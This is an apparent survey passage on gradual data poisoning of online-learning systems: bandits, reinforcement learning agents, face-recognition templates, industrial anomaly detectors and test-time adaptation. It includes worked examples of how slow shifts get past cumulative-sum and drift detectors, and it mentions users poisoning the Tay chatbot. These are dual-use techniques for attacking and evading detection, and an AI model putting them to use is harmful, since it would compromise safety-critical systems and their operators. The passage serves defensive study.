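*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) analyses the same effect in bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several options and learn from the reward each one gives. An attacker who can lower the rewards can make the algorithm choose one particular option in almost every round. The total change needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it. It grows this slowly because the attacker has to act only when the algorithm chooses a different option, which happens less and less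 often.

Reinforcement learning covers the more general case, in which an action also changes the situation the learner faces next. The learner, called an agent, chooses actions using a rule called a policy, which it revises according to the rewards it receives. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) points out that this makes poisoning harder in some ways. The attacker cannot study the training data in advance because the agent has not generated them yet. An attack can also backfire, since a worse step may lead the agent to higher rewards that it would otherwise have missed. In the paper's simulations, which ranged from balancing a pole to running, random poisoning sometimes helped the agent learn. The paper's method, which targets the updates where a small change to the data would alter the policy most, reduced the agents'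 rewards much more reliably.

An attacker who follows the agent's progress can also use the loop to steer it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) with an agent on a chain of five positions. Each move earned a reward of −0.1 and reaching the right-hand end earned 1, so the agent should always move right. The attacker could change each reward by up to Δ and wanted the agent to bump into the wall whenever it was at the left-hand end.

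The attack cannot succeed if Δ is too small. The agent weighted future rewards by 0.9 per step, so altering every reward by Δ can shift the estimated value of an action by at most Δ/(1 − 0.9), or 10Δ. The gap between the estimated values of two actions can therefore shrink by at most 20Δ. At the left-hand end, moving right was worth 0.139 more than hitting the wall, so the agent was safe if Δ was below 0.0069.

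When Δ was large, tracking the agent's estimates helped the attacker enormously. At Δ = 1, the best attack that did so needed only 13 steps to impose the behaviour permanently. On longer chains, the time needed grew in proportion to the number of positions for attackers who tracked the agent and exponentially for those who did not. The difference arises because an attacker who knows what the agent currently believes can lead it to the positions where it has to learn something false. At Δ = 0.1, however, tracking the agent brought no advantage.

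Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when rewards are bounded, as with a robot's grip score between 0 and 1, changing only the rewards or only the actions cannot guarantee a successful attack. An attacker who can change both can impose any policy without knowing the environment beforehand. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that an attack through rewards is also possible when the attacker starts without knowing the agent's algorithm or environment. Learning efficiently then becomes a disadvantage, because the agent also learns quickly from false rewards.

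The loop can end an attack. A tracker that has learned to rely on a marking may lose the vehicle once the marking is gone, and the driver can then no longer give it anything to learn from.

### What an attacker in the scene loses and keeps

Nearly all these attackers could edit data directly, and most could read the model. Recent work often makes the same assumptions. Hu and Duan assume an attacker who knows the learner's current state and dataset. *Online AutoML* (2026), which concerns network traffic from connected devices, poisons its data stream by flipping labels and adding noise. Even the "black-box" attacker of Sun and colleagues, which cannot see the policy, can read every observation. It also knows which learning algorithm the agent uses and changes the data before the agent learns from them.

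An attacker who can change only the scene loses most of the precision. The quiet phase of Pang and colleagues' attack requires computing a separate pixel change for each image from the model's weights, which someone on the ground cannot see. A camera that moves and adjusts its exposure would not record such faint patterns faithfully. The replanning attack also requires the current parameters, which a bystander cannot recover by watching a drone.

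Other sensors can weaken the attack further. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes a navigating robot that combines its camera image with readings the attacker cannot control. A fixed trigger often failed because those readings kept changing. Training with varied triggers made a printed one work more consistently on the real robot, but the attackers had planted the backdoor by retraining the policy on poisoned runs.

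The attacker in the scene still has the advantages that need little information. To push a running average in one direction, the attacker only needs to know enough about its current value to stay within the gate. The attacker may also be able to time the attack roughly, for example by being present when a system starts to learn or just before the moment that matters. The soap on the path required no access to the robot, and its effect continued after the soap was gone.

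The chatbot Tay is an early public example of poisoning by ordinary users. Zhang, Ma and colleagues recount that a group of Twitter users taught it to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release. These users had no access to its software, but they could type exactly what they wanted it to learn from and read its replies. Someone who can only place objects in front of a camera has less control over the input and gets less feedback.

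Huang and colleagues' simulated drones come closer to this situation, since visible objects were enough to poison them. But the published results do not show whether early triggers did more harm than late ones, or whether a poisoned drone flew to places that made the poisoning worse.

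## Why is gradual poisoning hard to detect, and when is it caught?

A gradual attack may take thousands of updates, and each of them gives the defender a chance to notice something. The argument that such attacks are nevertheless hard to detect has five premises:

1. A system that learns in operation has no finished dataset that anyone could audit.
2. The model that engineers tested is not the one now running.
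3. Each observation the model learns from is a real recording.
4. The standard for what counts as normal moves with the model.
5. Honest changes in the surroundings look much like an attack.

All five are true of some systems, but each has an answer that works at least some of the time.

### Can anyone audit the data or the model?

Some devices keep no data to audit. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* (2024) describes a vibration monitor for factory machines that updates its weights from each new measurement and doesn't need the earlier ones. According to the paper, most defences against poisoning are designed for cloud computers and batches of data, so they are hard to use on a small device that has to learn immediately.

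But designers can choose to store the data. Industrial plants usually have a server, called a historian, that records every sensor reading. If operators retrain an attack detector on those records, a finished dataset exists before each retraining. A drone could keep one frame from every batch of 32, which at 100 kilobytes per frame would take about 110 megabytes for ten minutes of video. Someone would still have to recover the drone and examine the frames, and Draganov and colleagues found that such a search can fail even when the data are complete.

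Because the model keeps changing, the system would have to audit it repeatedly, for example by testing it after every few updates on labelled images stored on board. This would have revealed the poisoning in the simulated navigation drone, which lost much of its accuracy on clean images, but not in the target-following drone, which lost none. Testing would reveal a backdoor like that one only if the images included the trigger or something close to it, and the defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

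### When real recordings disagree

A scene-only attack edits no pixels, so searching for edited pixels finds nothing. But unedited recordings can still contradict one another. If a level sensor shows a tank emptying while the flow meters show more water going in than out, at least one of the instruments is wrong, and a detector that monitors all of them can raise an alarm.

The order of the recordings can also reveal an attack. A vehicle might look slightly brighter than usual in a single frame by chance, but 500 such frames in a row would be hard to explain that way.

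### How to add up small deviations

A cumulative-sum test detects runs of this kind. Let x(t) be the distance of observation t from the normal mean, measured in standard deviations. The test keeps a running total, which starts at 0:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The test subtracts a small allowance k at each step, so S tends to fall when nothing has changed. The maximum keeps S from dropping below 0, because otherwise S would fall so low during a long normal period that it would hide a later shift. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold.

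Suppose k is 0.25 and the first four observations are 0.9, −0.2, 0.6 and 1.1. S starts at 0 and becomes 0.65, 0.20, 0.55 and then 1.40. None of these observations is unusual, since about three in ten normal readings lie more than 0.5 above the mean.

If an attacker has raised the mean by 0.5, each observation adds 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to S on average. With a threshold of 5, the alarm comes after roughly 5/0.25 = 20 observations. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) gives the general estimate as the threshold divided by the difference between the shift and k, which is 0.25 here. An attacker who keeps the shift below 0.25 gives S no upward trend but can't move the mean very far.

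A threshold of 5 would be too low for a camera. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every 140 observations, or every 2.4 seconds at 60 frames per second. Raising the threshold to 20 increases the average time between false alarms to almost an hour and a half, and the test still detects the shift after about 80 observations. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent because neighbouring video frames resemble each other.

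### How a moving baseline erases the signal

The calculation assumes that the normal mean stays at its pre-attack value. But a system that keeps learning re-estimates the mean from data that includes the attacker's readings.

Suppose the baseline is a running average with a step size of 0.05. After a sudden shift of 0.5, the gap between the readings and the baseline shrinks by 5% with every observation. Ignoring random variation, S climbs for 14 observations, reaches 1.6 and then falls, because the remaining gap is smaller than k. A slower baseline keeps the gap open longer. With a step size of 0.01, S reaches 5 after about 26 observations, only slightly later than with a fixed baseline.

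An attacker who shifts the readings gradually enough can avoid the alarm even when the baseline adapts slowly. Suppose the attacker raises the mean by 0.001 standard deviations per observation. With a fixed baseline, S starts to climb once the shift exceeds 0.25 and reaches 5 after about 350 observations, by which point the mean has moved only 0.35. But a baseline with a step size of 0.05 moves with the readings, as the moving gate did. It trails them by just 0.02, far less than k, so S never starts to climb. After 10,000 observations, less than three minutes of video, the mean has moved by 10 standard deviations.

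Minato and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied a cumulative-sum test to the errors of an adaptive random forest. This classifier is a group of decision trees that keep learning, and it replaces a tree when that tree's errors suggest that conditions have changed. In simulated financial data containing 1,080 shifts, the test detected none. When it monitored a single tree without a replacement mechanism, it detected 932.

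The forest had corrected its errors before enough accumulated to trigger an alarm. In separate simulations, ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of this correction. Large shifts could also be harder to detect than moderate ones, because the forest adapted to them faster. At a threshold of 25, the test detected 92% of the shifts that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50.

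Other tests are less vulnerable to this. One that compares the average error in two stretches of recent data detected 1,063 of the 1,080 shifts, even with the adaptive forest. The cumulative-sum test detected 913 when it monitored a forest without the replacement mechanism, but such a forest is less accurate after a change. After a severe shift in another simulation, the forest without replacement was about 74.5% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest. An engineer could run both forests and use the less adaptive one only to detect shifts.

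Comparing windows of data works less well against a slow attack. If the mean rises by 0.001 standard deviations per reading, the means of two neighbouring windows of 100 readings differ by 0.1 standard deviations on average, while chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.14. The windows have to be longer or further apart, which also gives legitimate changes more time to build up between them.

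Minato and colleagues ran their experiments without an attacker, and their tests require the correct label soon after every prediction. A drone that labels its own frames doesn't have those correct labels. If it compares its predictions with pseudo-labels from the same model, it will measure zero error no matter how far the model has drifted.

Adaptation can also cause so many alarms that an operator would probably start to ignore them. In one of the real data streams that Minato and colleagues tested, the cumulative-sum test raised 86 alarms for one true change when it monitored the adaptive forest, compared with 7 when it monitored the single tree. They attribute the extra alarms to new trees that made many mistakes before they had learned enough.

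### Why an alarm does not identify an attack

The cumulative-sum test uses only the readings, so if dusk and a dark sheet lower a vehicle's brightness by the same amount in every frame, S takes the same values in both cases. An alarm shows only that something changed, and a system designed to adapt may respond by learning from the change.

*Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* reports an experiment in which this happened. The vibration monitor contains a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The user trains it on a healthy machine, so it reconstructs normal vibration well and abnormal vibration badly, and the monitor reports a fault when the error is large. Because a machine may have several normal modes, the monitor can hold several autoencoders and uses whichever gives the smallest error. A drift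 test measures how far the average of recent measurements has moved from the training average. Its value is about 1 when nothing has changed. When the value rises above 2, the monitor starts a new autoencoder and trains it on the new data.

The researchers mounted the sensor on two cooling fans, one of which had a weight on a blade that made it vibrate abnormally. During training, only the healthy fan ran, but a nearby speaker played a sound that made the sensor register vibrations like those of the unbalanced fan. The drift test correctly detected the change, and the monitor trained a second autoencoder on the false vibration. When the unbalanced fan later ran, this autoencoder reproduced its vibration well, and the monitor reported that the machine was normal.

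This attack was abrupt rather than gradual, and the researchers demonstrated it on one kind of fault. The user had run the fan in only one mode, so a second autoencoder should have looked suspicious, but the researchers assume that users never check the state of the training. Even a user who did check would have had to work out whether the fan had a second normal mode.

### Can a system tell an attack from natural drift?

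Researchers classify drift by its speed and by what changes. According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), an abrupt drift replaces one set of conditions with another at once. In a gradual drift, the two alternate and the new one becomes more frequent. In an incremental drift, a single set of conditions changes continuously. An attacker can imitate abrupt drift by hanging up a sheet, gradual drift by showing it in more and more frames, and incremental drift by darkening it little by little.

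The same paper distinguishes virtual drift, in which the inputs change, from real drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. Virtual drift can be detected without labels, but detecting real drift typically requires them. A new marking on a vehicle causes virtual drift, because the images change but the correct answer is still "vehicle".

Oda (2026) points out in *What Changed?* that common detectors do not make this distinction. Those that monitor errors treat every alarm as real drift, while those that monitor inputs can report only virtual drift. Oda's monitor identified the type correctly in all 40 test runs, without a miss or a false alarm, although a sample of that size is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. The type matters because Oda recommends retraining only for real drift. For virtual drift, it is better to collect more data or reweight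 the existing data.

A system that followed this advice might avoid learning from a marking without deciding who put it there. But it would need correct labels to confirm that the relation between images and answers was unchanged, and a self-labelling drone doesn't have them. The system also couldn't infer intent from the type of drift, since mud and paint both change how a vehicle looks without changing what it is.

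Identifying the cause of a drift may make poisoning easier to detect. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) simulated changes in different parts of the underlying process, and each kind of change left a distinct pattern in the data and in the model's predictions. For example, dusk darkens the road and the trees along with the vehicle, while a dark sheet darkens only the vehicle. A tracker that measured the vehicle's brightness relative to the road could distinguish dusk from the sheet, but not the sheet from mud on the vehicle. Barboza simulated natural changes, but not an attacker imitating one.

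### What a steady direction reveals

An attacker keeps pushing the stored record of a person's face towards the same point, while light, viewing angle and expression change how the face looks in photographs in varying directions. Ten equal steps in one direction end ten steps from the start, compared with typically about 3.2 steps if the directions are random.

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) uses this difference to detect attacks on face recognition. The systems it studies store a set of samples for each user, called a template, and compare new faces with it. When the system accepts a face, it adds the new sample to the template to keep up with changes in the user's appearance.

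The attacker wants the system to accept both the user and the attacker. At first the attacker's face is too different from the user's, so the attacker wears glasses with a coloured pattern that moves the network's description of the face towards the user's. The system accepts the disguised face and adds it to the template, which extends the range of faces it will accept next time. The attacker repeats this with weaker and weaker disguises until the system accepts the attacker without glasses.

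Lovisotto and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, drawing the glasses digitally onto photographs. An attacker who knew the network succeeded in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts, compared with about 15% for one who had to design the glasses on a different network. The system's ordinary error rates hardly changed, so routine monitoring would not have revealed the attack.

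The check for a steady direction detected more than 99% of the attacks after two poisoned samples. Legitimate changes can also have a steady direction, as when someone grows a beard, and Lovisotto and colleagues included such changes in the test. With the check set to miss poisoned updates as often as it flagged legitimate ones, both error rates were between 7% and 14%. If one in a thousand of these updates came from an attacker, there would be at least 70 false alarms for every attack. A phone can handle a false alarm by asking for a PIN before it updates the template, but a drone in flight may have nobody available to confirm the change. Dusk would also trigger such a check, because it shifts every frame in the same direction.

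An attacker who knew about the check could take detours, but would then need more samples. In a system that locks after several failed attempts, each extra sample adds to the risk of a lockout.

### Industrial detectors that resisted poisoning

The best evidence that gradual poisoning can fail comes from industrial control. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied detectors that operators periodically retrain on recent sensor data, leaving out anything that raised an alarm. The attacker controls a sensor and wants to hide a later attack, such as reporting a low water level so that a full tank overflows. The attacker first feeds in false readings just below the alarm threshold, then moves them closer to the planned attack after each retraining. Kravchik and Shabtai assumed that the attacker knows the detector completely, including its weights and when it retrains.

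The detector was an autoencoder that raised an alarm when a reading differed from its reconstruction by more than 0.2. Kravchik and Shabtai generated the poison in two ways. The simpler method moved the readings step by step from normal values to the planned attack, and shortened the step whenever one raised an alarm. The other used the network's gradients to calculate which change would help the attack most. With both methods, they retrained the detector after each step and checked that clean data still raised no alarm.

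The first tests used artificial waves that ran between −1 and 1. When the detector processed a long stretch of the wave at once, gradual poisoning could hide false readings that differed from the true ones by up to 0.4. Reaching 0.4 took more poisoned samples than the original training set contained, and any attempt to go further raised an alarm on either the poisoned or the clean data.

Detectors in plants usually process short, overlapping windows, so one false reading affects several reconstructions. With such a detector, poisoning could hide a raised reading at the bottom or on the slope of the wave. Neither method could hide a significant change at the top, where a raised reading exceeds the normal range.

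Kravchik and Shabtai then used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant for research in Singapore. They selected ten attacks that falsified sensor readings, and poisoning could not hide any of them at full size. Most pushed a reading far outside its usual range, in one case to 1.8 on a scale where readings in the training data never exceeded 1.

When the researchers shrank the attacks, four of the ten went undetected, one of them without any poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of the four, and lowering the alarm threshold to 0.1 stopped the other.

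The sensors in a plant measure connected parts of one physical process, which probably explains much of this resistance. To accept a false water level, the detector has to learn a false relation between level and flow, which makes it reconstruct normal data badly and raise false alarms. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the small size of their network also helped, because they could not adjust its few parameters without affecting its output on normal data. Large image networks are less likely to have this protection, since a trigger can rely on parameters that training on ordinary images never corrects.

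### Why later tests succeeded more often

The same research group soon got different results. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, hid all seven SWaT attacks they tried, each in at least one configuration. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, report the same SWaT results and add two other water systems and a simulated chemical plant. But the SWaT tests differed from the earlier ones in several ways:

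| | 2020 | 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, as recorded at the plant | Seven, re-created by altering normal recordings |
| Size of the false readings | Often far outside the normal range | Changes no larger than the width of the normal range |
| Signals the detector monitored | Two, or four in follow-up tests | Three or four |
| Readings per window | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Attacks hidden at full size | None | All seven, in at least one configuration |

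The researchers re-created the attacks because the original recordings contain only the false readings, not what the sensors would have measured without an attack. The later results therefore show that gradual poisoning can hide sizeable attacks, but they do not show that the 2020 result was wrong for the attacks tested then.

In the 2022 tests, longer windows and lower alarm thresholds also made poisoning harder to hide. With windows of two readings, the simpler method needed one poisoned sample, covering a whole stretch of readings, to hide a false rise in one tank's water level. With windows of 30, it needed 15. In another attack, the reported level fell by one millimetre per second. One or two samples were enough at an alarm threshold of 0.2, because even the unpoisoned detector barely reacted to such a slow change. At a threshold of 0.1, poisoning worked only with the shortest window.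 Lowering the threshold to 0.05 caused no false alarms on the SWaT data, so the attacker's success was partly due to a threshold set higher than necessary.

Kravchik and colleagues found that, on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any attack that its output range allowed. Many of these attacks required several times as much poisoned data as the original training set. The researchers point out that such a long attack gives a human operator time to notice, and that natural drift may make the poison ineffective before the attacker can use it.

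The attacker also needs to know the detector well. When the researchers prepared poison for the autoencoder and used it against a network of a different design, it failed in all 70 configurations. Poison carried over better to a detector that differed only in its training algorithm. The paper's results table lists 16 configurations in which the poison worked against the original detector. It also worked in 9 of these when the detector was trained with a second algorithm, and in 13 with a third. The paper's text divides 9 and 13 by 32 instead of 16, which understates how often the poison carried over.

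Poisoning the data in a running plant has side effects that poisoning a recorded dataset does not. Kravchik and colleagues tested this with the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. When they falsified a flow reading, the plant's controllers moved a valve in response, which changed levels and flows elsewhere. Those changes could raise an alarm or shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. The researchers had to train one model to predict how the other signals would respond and a second to predict shutdowns.

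With both models, the researchers poisoned the detector in all four attacks they had designed. Before the poisoning, it raised between 73 and 349 alerts during each attack. Afterwards, it raised none in three of the attacks, and in the fourth it raised alerts only right before the plant shut down. A drone also acts on what it has learned, so an unusual flight path might reveal poisoning that a test of its network would miss.

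### Is gradual poisoning harder to detect than offline poisoning?

None of the experiments described here fairly compares gradual and sudden poisoning by giving both attackers the same amount of poison and measuring how often a detector catches each. Wang and Chaudhuri gave different attackers the same number of alterations, but they measured damage, not detection. The claim that gradual poisoning is harder to detect therefore rests on how such poisoning works, especially the moving baseline, and on separate experiments with different systems and attackers.

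Kravchik and colleagues, however, added all the poison to the training set at once in some of their tests, and they note that an online detector makes poisoning harder because it tests each sample before learning from it. A gradual attacker has to pass that test every time, while an offline attacker may face only one inspection or none.

To settle the question, researchers could use the same network, trigger and number of poisoned frames in two runs. In one, they would mix the frames into a training set; in the other, they would present them in order during operation. They would test the same detector on both runs. They would also need to test it for false alarms on clean runs with natural changes such as dusk, because a detector that flagged every change would catch both attacks.

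## How vulnerable are models that adapt to unlabelled inputs, and does the damage last?

When no check stops a poisoned input, the harm depends on how the system learns from it. In test-time adaptation, a model responds to a batch of unlabelled inputs mainly by recomputing the statistics it uses to normalise its features, or by changing some of its weights to make its predictions more confident. Many methods do both. Either way, one person's input can change the prediction for someone else's, but how long the damage lasts depends on which of these the model does.

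### How one input changes the prediction for another

An image network computes many features, such as how strongly a certain texture appears. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature h:

z = γ(h − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the feature's mean and σ is its standard deviation. The network learned the scale γ and the shift β in training. A frozen network takes μ and σ from its training data. In fog, most features change, so the stored values no longer fit. The first form of adaptation replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, which removes any shift that all the images share.

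But every image in the batch now affects μ and σ. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across 200 images, and an attacker raises it by 20 units in ten of them. The total rises by 200, so the mean rises by 1. The ten outliers also increase the variance from 1 to 20, which makes σ about 4.5. With γ = 1 and β = 0, an image that the attacker didn't alter, with h = 0.5, goes from z = 0.5 to z = −0.11, which flips its sign. Another unaltered image, with h = 3, drops from z = 3 to z = 0.45.

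If the system recomputes μ and σ for each batch, this damage ends with the batch. Some methods keep a running average instead, so the shift carries over to later batches.

The second form of adaptation changes weights. TENT, a widely used method, adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. It usually makes its predictions for a batch before applying the update, so each update affects later inputs.

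The toy landing model from the drone missions shows what can go wrong. As before, it reports a pad if an image's score s is positive, and p is the probability it gives to a pad, but now it can change only β, a number added to every score. A gradient step that lowers entropy changes β as follows:

β ← β + η × (average of s × p × (1 − p))

Images with positive scores push β up, and images with negative scores push it down. Suppose half of each batch comes from an attacker and scores 1.5 at first, while the other half consists of genuine images of bare ground that score −0.2. With η = 0.5, the score for bare ground becomes positive after five updates, and the model starts to report a pad there. If the attacker then leaves, the genuine images keep pushing β up because their scores are now positive. If the bare ground had scored −1.5 at the start, the two halves would have cancelled out and β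 would not have moved. So genuine data protect or repair such a model only if it still classifies enough of them correctly.

### The first attacks

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presented the Distribution Invading Attack, which mainly exploits normalisation. The attacker knows the model's current weights and can see every other image in the batch, as a malicious insider might, but doesn't need to know which adaptation method the victim uses. They choose one image and a wrong class for it, then calculate pixel values for a few images of their own that shift the batch statistics and push the model towards that class.

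Wu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on batches of 200 images. On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial fog, noise, blur and other corruptions, ten malicious images (5% of the batch) made the model give the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials. The attack was less effective on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to small pictures in ten classes. Ten malicious images succeeded in only about a quarter of trials, and 40 succeeded in 83% to 93%. The attack can also make the model less accurate overall. With 20 malicious images per batch, the error rate on the other ImageNet-C images rose from 48% to 79% for a model that only recomputed its statistics.

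In these tests, the attacker's images could contain any pixel values. When Wu and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, which is barely visible, the attack needed 32 images for a success rate near 100%. They also disguised the attack as artificial snow, using a pattern calculated for the purpose, and 20 of these images succeeded in 64% of trials. Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid this risk, but they usually perform worse.

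Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, gave the attacker much less information. Their attacker cannot see the model's weights, design or answers, or anyone else's images, but knows the adaptation method and has pictures similar to the training data. The attacker can train a substitute model on these pictures and use it to prepare the poison. The researchers attacked TENT and three other methods. RPL resembles TENT but uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. DUA keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics. TTT rotates each new image and trains the network to recognise the rotation.

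The paper's best-known result is that ten poisoned images lowered a model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The introduction attributes this result to TTT, but the starting accuracy and the graph cited in the results section are for DUA. The attacker needed only to add random noise to images to poison DUA, and did not need a substitute model.

DUA's update rule helps explain why ten images were enough. The first image moves the running averages 9.9% of the way towards its own statistics, and each later image moves them a little less, down to a minimum of 0.5%. If the first ten images are all poisoned, they determine 55% of the statistics. The same ten images would determine only about 5% if they arrived after several hundred genuine ones. Wang and Chaudhuri found the same weakness in other online learners whose step size decays quickly.

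TTT was the easiest to damage, and 100 poisoned images cut its accuracy on blurred pictures by 37 percentage points, to 27%. TENT and RPL needed far more poison. After 40 batches of 200 poisoned images (8,000 in all), accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast had dropped by 13 to 15 points for TENT and 8 to 10 for RPL. When each batch had only a one-in-five chance of being poisoned, TENT lost 3 to 12 points, depending on the type of image. Cong and colleagues attribute TTT's greater vulnerability to the fact that it updates all the weights that extract features, while the other methods update only the normalisation layers.

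### What happened under stricter rules

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* argues that both studies gave the attacker unrealistic advantages. Wu and colleagues let the attacker read the model's current weights and other people's images, and Cong and colleagues let the attacker deliver all the poison before genuine inputs arrive. Under the paper's stricter rules, the attacker knows the model's starting weights but not its current ones, sees only the model's answers to their own images, and has to mix the poison into the stream of genuine inputs.

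The paper adapted the two earlier attacks to these rules and designed stronger ones. The new attacks keep a copy of the model and train it to match the answers the attacker receives. They also make the internal features of the poisoned images resemble those of ordinary images, so that the damage carries over to other people's inputs. These are the error rates on other people's images from CIFAR-10-C, where the same model without any adaptation made 43.81% errors:

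| Adaptation method | No attack | Worse of the two 2023 attacks, adapted | Most damaging attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 33.78% | 73.86% |
| RPL | 21.00% | 22.36% | 72.40% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 23.37% | 45.20% |
| TTAC | 17.41% | 18.56% | 34.00% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 19.53% | 26.80% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.72% | 18.34% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 18.76% | 19.12% |

The older attacks lost most of their effect, and the paper concludes that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. This holds for CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights with earlier ones, but much less for TENT and RPL, which learn from every input. Even when poisoned, CoTTA made fewer than half as many errors as the frozen model, which does not adapt, while a poisoned TENT did much worse than the frozen model.

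The comparison also depends on the data. On ImageNet-C, the frozen model had an error rate of 82%, while the four methods tested there stayed at or below 78% under every attack. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT had an error rate of 60% without an attacker, against 46% for the frozen model, probably because it reinforced its own mistakes as the type of corruption kept changing. Two of the attacks lowered TENT's error rate, to 34% and 42%.

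The rules strictly limited what the attacker could know but left it wide freedom to alter the inputs. The attacker poisoned half of all inputs and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, compared with about 13% for Cong and colleagues and 3% in Wu and colleagues' barely visible version. Concentrating the poison in a short period instead of spreading it evenly made little difference. The average error rate under the strongest attack rose from 36.3% to 36.8%.

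Someone standing near a drone would not see the probabilities its model outputs. Without them, attacks that used only the model's starting weights raised TENT's error rate to as much as 63%, but EATA's only to 24% and SAR's to 22%.

### Triggers and shared updates

The attacks so far cause general errors or errors on one chosen image. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, made a model misclassify any image that carries a trigger, without poisoning the model's original training. The attacker knows the starting weights but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images. The attack combines a trigger on the victim's images with altered images that the attacker submits to the same batch. The altered images shift the batch statistics so that the model assigns images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

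The triggers were digital patches in the corners of the image or a faint wave pattern across all of it. When half of each batch came from the attacker, the attack succeeded on 67% to 97% of images with a trigger, depending on the dataset, trigger and adaptation method. Without the attacker's images, the trigger worked less than 4% of the time. Success averaged about 60% when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when it was mostly near 10%.

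Nguyen and Nguyen compared their attack with one that Rifat and colleagues published in 2025, which aims at whole classes of images. They adapted the earlier attack to use triggers, but it succeeded only 50% to 63% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 79% to 96% for their own. It also made the model predict the target class conspicuously often, which their attack largely avoided.

In tests on CoTTA, its averaging held the attack's success rate to about 13%, but simple changes to the attacker's images, such as blurring, cropping and flipping, raised it to about 41%. CoTTA's low error rates under general attacks therefore don't mean that it resists triggers equally well.

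The paper describes the result as backdoor-like behaviour. An ordinary backdoor still responds to its trigger after the attacker has left, but these success rates were measured on batches that contained the attacker's images. If the shift in batch statistics causes most of the effect, the trigger should stop working soon after those images stop arriving.

Poison can also spread between devices in a federated system, where each device adapts a shared model and a server averages their changes. If ten devices contribute equally, a poisoned one supplies a tenth of every average and so affects devices whose cameras never recorded the poison. Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, attacked such a system through a single device and report that performance fell substantially on the others. Their attacker sees the shared model but not the other devices' data or updates. The attacker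 also controls the device's training and keeps its updates small enough to avoid suspicion, which someone in the scene could not do. But a device that had picked up poison from its surroundings would spread it the same way.

### From digital images to a camera

All these attacks on test-time adaptation were digital. The attackers supplied image files and in most cases calculated the value of every pixel. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that their trigger could be a real patch on an object, but they tested it only digitally, and their attack would still need the altered images in the same batch. An attacker who can only change the scene cannot set pixel values or choose the position of each snowflake.

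Having to poison a large share of the inputs is less of an obstacle when the target is a drone, because one object can appear in every frame it learns from. DUA's weakness to random noise suggests that an attacker may not need a precise pattern if the method adapts too readily to unusual images. An attacker could try to produce unusual image statistics with a flashing light or a high-contrast sheet, but the noise experiments do not show whether that would work.

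### Do models recover when the poisoning stops?

Cong and colleagues tested whether the damage lasts by poisoning models and then giving them genuine images with the same corruption as the test images. In the example they describe in detail, a DUA model classified blurred images with 58.10% accuracy when it did not adapt. Its accuracy was 66.60% after 50 poisoned images followed by 500 genuine ones, and 66.17% after 500 poisoned images followed by 500 genuine ones, so the number of poisoned images made almost no difference once the model had seen enough genuine ones.

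DUA's running average explains this, because the weight of old images shrinks at the same rate however many there were. Under its update rule, the poisoned images still determine about 6% of the statistics in the first case and 8% in the second. Recovery is less complete after fewer genuine images. When 100 genuine images followed 20 poisoned ones, the poisoned images still determined about 27% of the statistics, and accuracy reached 64.47%.

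The order of the images mattered much more than their number. When the 500 genuine images came first and the 500 poisoned ones last, accuracy was 44.43% instead of 66.17%. Genuine data arriving between the stages of an accumulative attack could therefore undo some of the attacker's preparation.

The other three methods also recovered, and Cong and colleagues describe recovery as inevitable for their attacks. They leave the study of irreversible damage to future work. Temporary damage may be enough to crash a drone, since 500 images is about eight seconds of video at 60 frames per second, and a drone can crash in less time than that. Damage can also happen faster than improvement. In one test, 5,000 genuine images raised TTT's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, and 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6.

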